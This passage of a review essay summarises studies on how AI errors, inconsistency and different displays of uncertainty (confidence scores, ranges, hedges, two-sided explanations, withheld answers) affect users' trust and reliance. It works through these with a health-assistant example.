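The researchers didn't plant these contradictions, which appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and none of the 12 for right ones. The experiment therefore couldn't show how people react to a contradiction in the explanation for a right answer, and the lower agreement might partly reflect something else about those three questions.

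Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, dealt with both problems by using contradictory explanations for right and wrong answers alike. Their 604 participants agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones. Whether the answer was right had no reliable effect on agreement, probably because the researchers chose questions that few people could answer.

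Contradictions reduce reliance, but some of the answers that people reject because of them will be right. Whether rejecting contradictory answers is sensible depends on how often contradictions appear in right and wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and contradictions appear in 25% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Five wrong answers and four right ones then contain contradictions, so a contradiction lowers the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 44%. A reader who sees one should look the answer up before accepting or rejecting it.

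Changes between answers are closer to what people usually mean by erratic behaviour, but the evidence on them is weaker. Before their experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. One participant said, "Since it doesn't answer these simple questions consistently, I don't trust it as much." Another noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned it for three more rounds and reached the right answer. One reason participants gave for becoming more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

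People don't always react badly to variation. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) compared showing people one answer with showing them several at once, and found no statistically significant effect on how they perceived the system. In interviews, participants said they compared the answers to judge whether the model was reliable. Some took disagreement as a sign that the model knew a lot about the subject, and they valued a range of views on matters of opinion.

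The effect of inconsistent answers on trust probably depends on the setting. Several answers shown side by side look like a deliberate feature, but a patient who is told "see a doctor today" on Monday and "rest at home" on Tuesday, with the same symptoms and readings, has no such explanation for the difference. None of the experiments described here tested that situation directly.

### What people say and what they do

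In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and the always-right one 4.1. On the last question, 61% of them still switched to the always-wrong adviser's answer. In the second experiment, people without feedback judged correctly that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the others, but they followed all three equally often.

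Kim and colleagues observed a similar gap. When participants returned to their questions and asked ChatGPT to explain or defend its answers, their confidence rose or fell in 27 of 47 cases, but they changed their final answer in only three.

Attitudes can also change without affecting behaviour. In a first study by Chen and colleagues, people who watched a video presenting language models as tools trusted the models' output more than people who watched one presenting them as companions. Nine months later, new participants each watched one of the same videos and then used Theta's answers. The two audiences relied on those answers about equally, at 74% and 77%.

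These results make surveys about trust hard to interpret. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience of ChatGPT. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant one.

Respondents could report only the hallucinations they had noticed, and 14% weren't sure whether they had ever encountered one. The survey itself seems to have caused some of the loss of trust by showing an example of a hallucination. One respondent wrote that after seeing it, every answer AI had ever given them made them feel insecure. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. They didn't ask the five people who never used such tools about trust after hallucinations, or check whether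 people who reported losing trust had changed their behaviour.

Records of real conversations avoid the problem of self-reports but have their own gaps. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. The user visibly questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies and carried on in the rest.

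That figure doesn't measure distrust, because users may check an answer in another window, and the researchers counted only answers that got a reply, which leaves out anyone who closed the chat in disgust. Questions and objections clustered in certain conversations, but doubt at one turn was much less strongly linked to doubt at the next once Biswas and Lin separated differences between conversations from the order of the messages. This is at least compatible with the finding that people can reject one false claim and still trust the next.

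### When the system itself changes

Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for months can notice changes that a new user would miss. *The fragility of AI companionship* (Zhang and Xie, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who had formed close relationships with chatbots, most of them romantic. Many had seen a customised companion become generic and robotic, and forget earlier conversations, after an update or a technical fault. One user had created a character who couldn't walk because of an injured leg, but who later behaved as if the injury had never happened.

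Users found changes in the companies' rules just as unsettling. Some chatbots that had taken part in sexual role-play began to refuse it with a stock disclaimer, while others made unwanted advances. The system occasionally blocked messages from one user's companion. The user compared the companion to a girlfriend who suddenly disappears, and no longer felt safe confiding in it.

Few of the users Zhang and Xie described simply lost trust and left. Users asked the chatbot why it had changed, compared experiences in online forums, or learned which topics triggered a refusal and avoided them. One woman "downgraded" her relationship with ChatGPT from romantic partner to friend after a technical failure. Another found the experience better once she thought of the companion as a product. Some users, though, pulled back from the relationship altogether.

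Users can also react much more strongly when a company changes an app or shuts it down. When Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play in 2023, a public outcry led the company to restore it. After another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users felt grief comparable to losing a loved one.

The interviews can't show how often updates reduce trust. Zhang and Xie used Chinese social media to recruit people who had close relationships with chatbots, and asked them about moments of uncertainty. People who had deleted the app after a bad update were less likely to take part.

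People can distrust a company separately from its software. One user had exchanged only a few sentences with an AI "girlfriend" when it said it was attracted to the user and suggested taking the next step. The user took this as an attempt to sell a subscription. The app was probably working as its makers intended, so trust can fall without any erratic behaviour.

Some Claude Code users cancelled their subscriptions over the changes of spring 2026. Programmers get feedback similar to that in Jones and colleagues' experiments, because faulty code often fails when they run it. By contrast, a patient who follows bad advice to rest at home may recover anyway and never learn that the advice was wrong.

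### Faults that nobody notices

Together, these findings suggest that trust falls when users notice a fault and can attribute it to the system. Users cannot do both for many of the faults that arise from the four sources of uncertainty. The table applies this to the health assistant.

| Fault | What the patient sees | How she could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The oximeter reads two points too high because of her skin tone | An ordinary reading | A blood test |
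| The assistant takes "I took two" to mean readings when she meant tablets | "Thanks, I've noted that" | A reply that repeats what it assumed |
| The transcript drops a "no" | Advice for somebody with chest pain | Reading the transcript |
| The model guesses a dose | A confident sentence | Looking the dose up |
| The software picks at random between two close options | One firm instruction | Asking again |
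| A server fault puts Thai characters in an English answer | Obvious nonsense | Reading the answer |

The last fault is the easiest to notice and probably the least dangerous, since no patient will act on a sentence she can't read. Users can therefore trust a less accurate system more if its errors are harder to notice. Suppose one assistant gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and its users notice two of them, while another gives five wrong answers in 100 and its users notice all five. Users will trust the first assistant more because they have seen it make fewer mistakes.

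People can also miss a fault when the evidence is on the screen. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a study of people using older chatbots to learn software, found that most of them followed the chatbots' steps without questioning them. One participant kept trusting ChatGPT after it recommended a menu option that didn't exist. With a second assistant, 14 of 16 participants assumed the answer was correct because it was well formatted.

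Knowing a subject may help people resist persuasion less than expected. In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade of an answer in that field. People who reported enjoying effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Few participants claimed advanced knowledge, though, so the finding about expertise may not apply to a doctor reading medical advice.

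Erratic behaviour reduces some users' trust in some systems. A programmer will probably trust a tool less if it suddenly gets worse, but a patient may not lose trust in an assistant that is wrong in a steady, plausible way, even if it is wrong far more often than the programmer's tool.

### When trust should fall

Users are right to lose trust in a system they had trusted more than its accuracy justified. How far their trust should fall after one mistake depends on what they believed before. Suppose a patient thinks her assistant is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 60% of the time, so she expects it to be right 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one wrong answer should lower her estimate to 66%, while one right answer should raise it only to 78%.

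In this example, a mistake should therefore count three times as much as a success, so it isn't irrational for trust to fall faster than it rises. But whether she should stop using the assistant depends on her alternatives. If she would be right only 55% of the time on her own, an assistant that is right 66% of the time is still worth using, and dropping it would be the mistake that Dietvorst and colleagues described. If she can ring a nurse who is right 85% of the time, she should have preferred the nurse even before the assistant's mistake.

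The reason for a mistake also matters, because users should check a system more closely if it makes honest errors but stop using it if someone has instructed it to mislead them. Jones and colleagues' participants couldn't tell the two apart. Those whose adviser had always been wrong rated accidental error and deliberate deception almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the researchers had told the model to argue for the wrong answers.

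Users can also reasonably lose trust in a system's answers to one kind of question but not another. If an assistant tells a patient to take one tablet on Monday and two on Tuesday, and nothing about her has changed, she has good reason to check the dose with a pharmacist. She has much less reason to doubt the assistant's explanation of what an oximeter does.

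## Does telling users about uncertainty help them?

Showing users a system's uncertainty helps if they then accept more of its right answers and reject more of its wrong ones. A change in trust alone doesn't show whether it helped, because a warning can make people doubt right and wrong answers alike.

Suppose the health assistant is right 80% of the time and starts every answer with "I'm not sure, but". If patients then accept 20 percentage points fewer answers of both kinds, they will reject four more wrong answers in every 100, but also 16 more right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm each mistake does. Let $r$ be the share of answers that are right, and let $g$ and $w$ be the falls in acceptance of right and wrong answers. If rejecting a right answer costs $K$ and accepting a wrong one costs $L$, the average benefit per answer is

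$$(1-r)\,w\,L - r\,g\,K$$

The net benefit of the warning here is $0.04L - 0.16K$, where $L$ is the harm from accepting a wrong answer and $K$ is the harm from rejecting a right one. The warning is therefore worthwhile only if $L$ is more than four times $K$, which may be the case when a user asks about a drug dose but is unlikely when they ask about a recipe.

### Early experiments with devices

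Some of the clearest evidence for showing uncertainty comes from *Evaluating the Effects of Displaying Uncertainty in Context-Aware Applications* (Antifakos, Schwaninger and Schiele, 2004). Its two user studies simulated a device that helps people remember things by recognising their situation, and varied how reliable the recognition was. People did better at a memory task when the device showed its uncertainty. This is stronger evidence than a rise in trust would be, because it concerns performance.

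A year later, Antifakos, Kern and colleagues studied an imaginary phone that chooses between ringing, vibrating and staying silent (*Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence*, 2005). Fourteen students watched five-second videos of 30 everyday situations, such as sitting in a tram or attending a lecture. For each one, they rated whether they would check the phone's choice. The phone's confidence was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a bar on the screen showed it in half of the trials.

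With the bar, students were less inclined to check when the confidence shown was 0.7 or 0.9, but not when it was 0.5. The researchers described this as an increase in trust. The more useful finding is that students were readier to check the cases most likely to be wrong. But the students only said what they would do, and the researchers had set the phone's error rate to depend on the confidence shown. Few real products could match confidence to error rate so closely.

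Later results were less favourable. One phone program filled in web forms automatically, using rules that gave each possible entry a probability. Users took slightly longer and made slightly more errors with a version that showed its uncertainty than with one that didn't. This is probably because people can check their own name or postcode at a glance, so a confidence display only gives them more to read.

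Another experiment tested explanations in two applications, one that sensed the user's location and one that sensed sounds. The explanations improved people's impressions of an application that was highly certain, but harmed their impressions of one that behaved appropriately while showing low certainty.

A well-calibrated system cannot avoid expressing doubt about some answers that turn out to be right. Of the answers it gives with 60% confidence, about 60% will be right, and its doubt about those will look unnecessary in hindsight.

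### A number

The simplest uncertainty display for a language model is a confidence score. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three versions on 192 American adults who had degrees but no medical jobs. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with help from prepared GPT-4o-mini answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

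One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or text with the most uncertain words highlighted in red.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
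| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. Highlighting made people agree with the model more often overall, possibly because most words had no strong highlight and so looked reliable. The colour showed only how probable each word was, and a model can give a high probability to a false statement.

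Showing scores for each step also reduced web searches. People who saw them searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Some may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

The study tested displays that developers can build today, so it doesn't show how a more accurate score could affect users. The researchers used the model's own estimates, which are often overconfident, without selecting for quality. Each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the results reflect the method as well as the level of detail.

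Even an accurate confidence score may not lead to better decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve. Poelitz and colleagues attribute this to the fact that people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. A low score therefore helps a patient only if she has a better source of advice to turn to.

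Users also need to know what a percentage refers to. In *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 26 people crossed a virtual road in front of a driverless car. In some trials, the car's front screen showed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In others, the car signalled its uncertainty by braking unevenly.

Participants preferred the percentage and found it clearer. But "20%" beside those words could mean doubt about whether someone is there or about whether the car should stop. The car stopped in every trial, so the experiment couldn't show whether a low figure would keep anyone from walking in front of a car that was about to make a mistake.

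### A range

A range is a good way to show uncertainty about quantities such as oxygen levels. If a reading of 93 has a standard deviation of 2 points, the assistant could show "probably between 89 and 97". A patient who knows that 92 is the threshold for going to hospital can then see that her true level may be above or below that, and measure again.

Showing users a range alongside an average estimate can increase their trust in a system before they use it. *Missing Pieces* followed 51 gig drivers in four American cities who received recommended working hours with estimates of what they would earn. Some saw only an average, while others also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. Before using the tool, drivers who saw ranges rated their trust at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for those who saw only averages. The researchers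 had expected ranges to reduce trust.

After seven days of use, the ratings were 3.52 and 3.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In interviews, three drivers said they had focused to some extent on the optimistic figure in the range, and one lost trust because the pessimistic figure seemed too low to be believable.

Reliance followed a different pattern from trust. Compared with the group shown weekly averages, drivers relied on the tool more when they saw an estimate for each day. They also relied on it more when it described its range more cautiously, as what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average. But the measure counted a missed survey as a failure to rely on the tool, and only 33 of the 51 drivers finished. The study also didn't measure whether anyone chose better hours, so it can't show whether the ranges helped.

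Professionals can misread ranges too. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts, used forecasts of patients' needs and staff absences. A shaded band around each forecast showed where the true value would probably fall, and an information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

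Participants were very good at finding the days that needed more or fewer staff, with an average F1 score of 0.94. But they scored only 0.31 when asked which days had the least certain forecast of absences, and 0.38 when asked which had the most certain forecast of patients' needs.

The bands also reduced participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Lower confidence could be an improvement if they had been too sure before, but people who can't tell which forecasts are uncertain don't know which ones to doubt. Adding a chart that compared past forecasts with what happened helped participants find more of the days when the absence forecast was uncertain, but it didn't help with the question about patients' needs.

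Uncertainty may be easier to use when it is expressed as a whole-number frequency. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when it expressed its uncertainty this way. The assistant would say, for example, "about 6 in 10 patients like you needed a doctor".

Any range covers only the errors its makers included. If the assistant's range of "89 to 97" accounts only for random noise, it will be centred too high for a patient whose skin tone raises the reading by two points.

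### Words

People can understand phrases such as "probably" and "I think" without knowing statistics, but they interpret them differently in different contexts. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that models' hedges often don't match their internal confidence.

Readers also infer confidence from text without hedges. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' default explanations, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). A calibrated model could therefore still mislead its users, because they see its prose and not its probabilities.

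First-person hedges make people more cautious about accepting an answer, but two later accounts of a 2024 experiment differ on whether they make people more accurate. In the experiment, Kim and colleagues compared confident answers with answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". According to Poelitz and colleagues, hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues report that "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on the model when it was wrong, and that an impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but", was less effective.

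The puzzle experiment described earlier shows why it matters which moves are hedged. Poelitz and colleagues added hedges to moves for which the model's entropy was high, and 69% of the hedged moves were wrong. Hedging moves at random would have done almost as well, because about 64% of all moves in this part of the experiment were wrong.

When a correct move carried one of these hedges, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. When a wrong move had no hedge, acceptance rose from 56% to 62%. The rise may be chance, but it could also be because people took the absence of a hedge as a sign that the move was safe.

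If a health assistant's hedges had the same overall effect, they would lower users' acceptance of right answers by about 18 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 7. For an assistant that is right 80% of the time, those hedges would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

### Alternatives and evidence

Another approach is to show users what else might be true so that they can judge for themselves. Palod and colleagues paid high-school graduates 25 cents for each correct judgement of whether a model's answer to a difficult maths, physics or chemistry problem was right. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each group of 25 saw the answers with a different kind of explanation. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the published results.

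| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

A one-sided argument led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments on both sides led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

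Palod and colleagues concluded that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the full reasoning produced the same share of correct judgements. The two-sided version is the better choice when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. The 6.6-point gain over showing the answer alone is also uncertain. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the gain is only about 1.3 standard errors, even if all the judgements were independent.

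Evidence can make people more sceptical without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a model's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims in the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and shows what the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used it to edit AI-written drafts about missions to Mars, and did a similar task with ordinary source citations.

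Trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with the new interface and 4.22 with citations. But the edited drafts were about equally close to the originals, at 0.75 and 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no changes. Participants also found the new interface harder to use. They were unpaid volunteers who were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each task, so they may have had little patience for checking claims one by one.

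The measure of reliance counts how many words people changed, not whether they removed errors. Correcting one false number does more good than rewriting three accurate sentences. The result shows that lower trust didn't lead to more editing, but it doesn't show whether the edits were better.

*U-Lens* (2026), a design for long answers, divides the user's work into finding uncertainty, evaluating it and responding to it. In these terms, the NASA interface helped users find unsupported claims, but users still had to do most of the work of responding to them.

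Offering alternatives helps most when the user already knows which one is right. A patient can easily choose between "I've had chest pain" and "I've had no chest pain" because she knows what she said. If the alternatives are two possible causes of her breathlessness, she can't tell which is right, so the assistant needs to suggest a test or a doctor.

### A question or silence

A question gives the user a way to help resolve the uncertainty, and the earlier calculations show when asking is worth the interruption. When the models in the puzzle experiment did ask questions, they almost always named the pieces they couldn't tell apart. Specific questions like these are easier to answer than a vague "Could you clarify?" It is reasonable to infer that questions would help users more than hedges, but Poelitz and colleagues didn't test how people responded to the models' questions.

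The system can also use the reject option described earlier. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It is fairly confident on 70 of them and gets 63 right, while it is doubtful on the other 30 and gets 15 right. If it withholds the doubtful answers, a user who always follows its advice will act on 7 wrong answers instead of 22, but will also lose 15 right ones. Whether the user is better off depends on whether they have anyone else to ask.

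Direct evidence on thresholds is scarce. The closest evidence comes from research, cited by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, on language models that gave no direct answer. People relied less on bad advice, but they often took longer and didn't reliably get better at relying on the model only when it was right.

An assistant should also tell users when it is withholding an answer. If it shows no alarm when it can't interpret a reading, a patient will probably assume she is well. Saying "I can't tell from this reading" prevents that mistake, and adding "ring your clinic if you feel breathless" lets her know when to get help.

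### A message for each source

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to a slipping clip and a misheard word, so it doesn't tell the patient how to respond to either. The table suggests more specific messages for the health assistant, but no experiment described here tested these exact messages on patients.

| Source | Possible message | What the patient can do | Support |
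|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | "The signal is weak. Warm your hand and try again." | Take another reading | Inference, though people in the phone experiment adjusted their checking to the confidence shown |
| Ambiguous context | "You took two tablets this morning. Is that right?" | Correct the assumption | Precise descriptions cut acceptance of wrong moves in the puzzle, but nobody tested the added question |
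| Data transformation | "I may have misheard. Did you say you have chest pain?" | Confirm or correct one phrase | Inference |
| Output generation, close decision | "See a doctor today because your reading is low. You could wait because it is normal for you." | Weigh the reasons against how she feels | One small test of two-sided arguments, in which the gain could be chance |
| Output generation, gap in knowledge | "I know little about your lung disease. Ask your clinic what reading is normal for you." | Ask someone who knows | Inference |

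*Show or Suppress?* (2021) studied explanations that list how much each input contributed to a prediction. If the assistant's explanation is "mainly because your oxygen is low" and the oxygen reading is unreliable, the explanation is unreliable too. The designer can show users that uncertainty, or reduce it by adjusting the model or the explanation so that uncertain inputs count for less.

In a simulation, the second method could make explanations more faithful when inputs were uncertain. People who tried the different versions in interviews disagreed about which were useful. Reducing the weight of a doubtful reading spares the patient an extra message, but it removes a reason for her to warm her hand and measure again. Showing her the problem is probably better when she can easily fix the input.

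The messages in the table also differ in whether the system must detect a problem before showing them. "The signal is weak" requires a sensor that can detect a weak signal, and "I may have misheard" requires a transcript that keeps the recogniser's uncertainty estimates.

The assistant can repeat back what it has assumed without any such detection. It could do this for every dose and for any symptom that would change its advice, which would give the patient one extra line to read.
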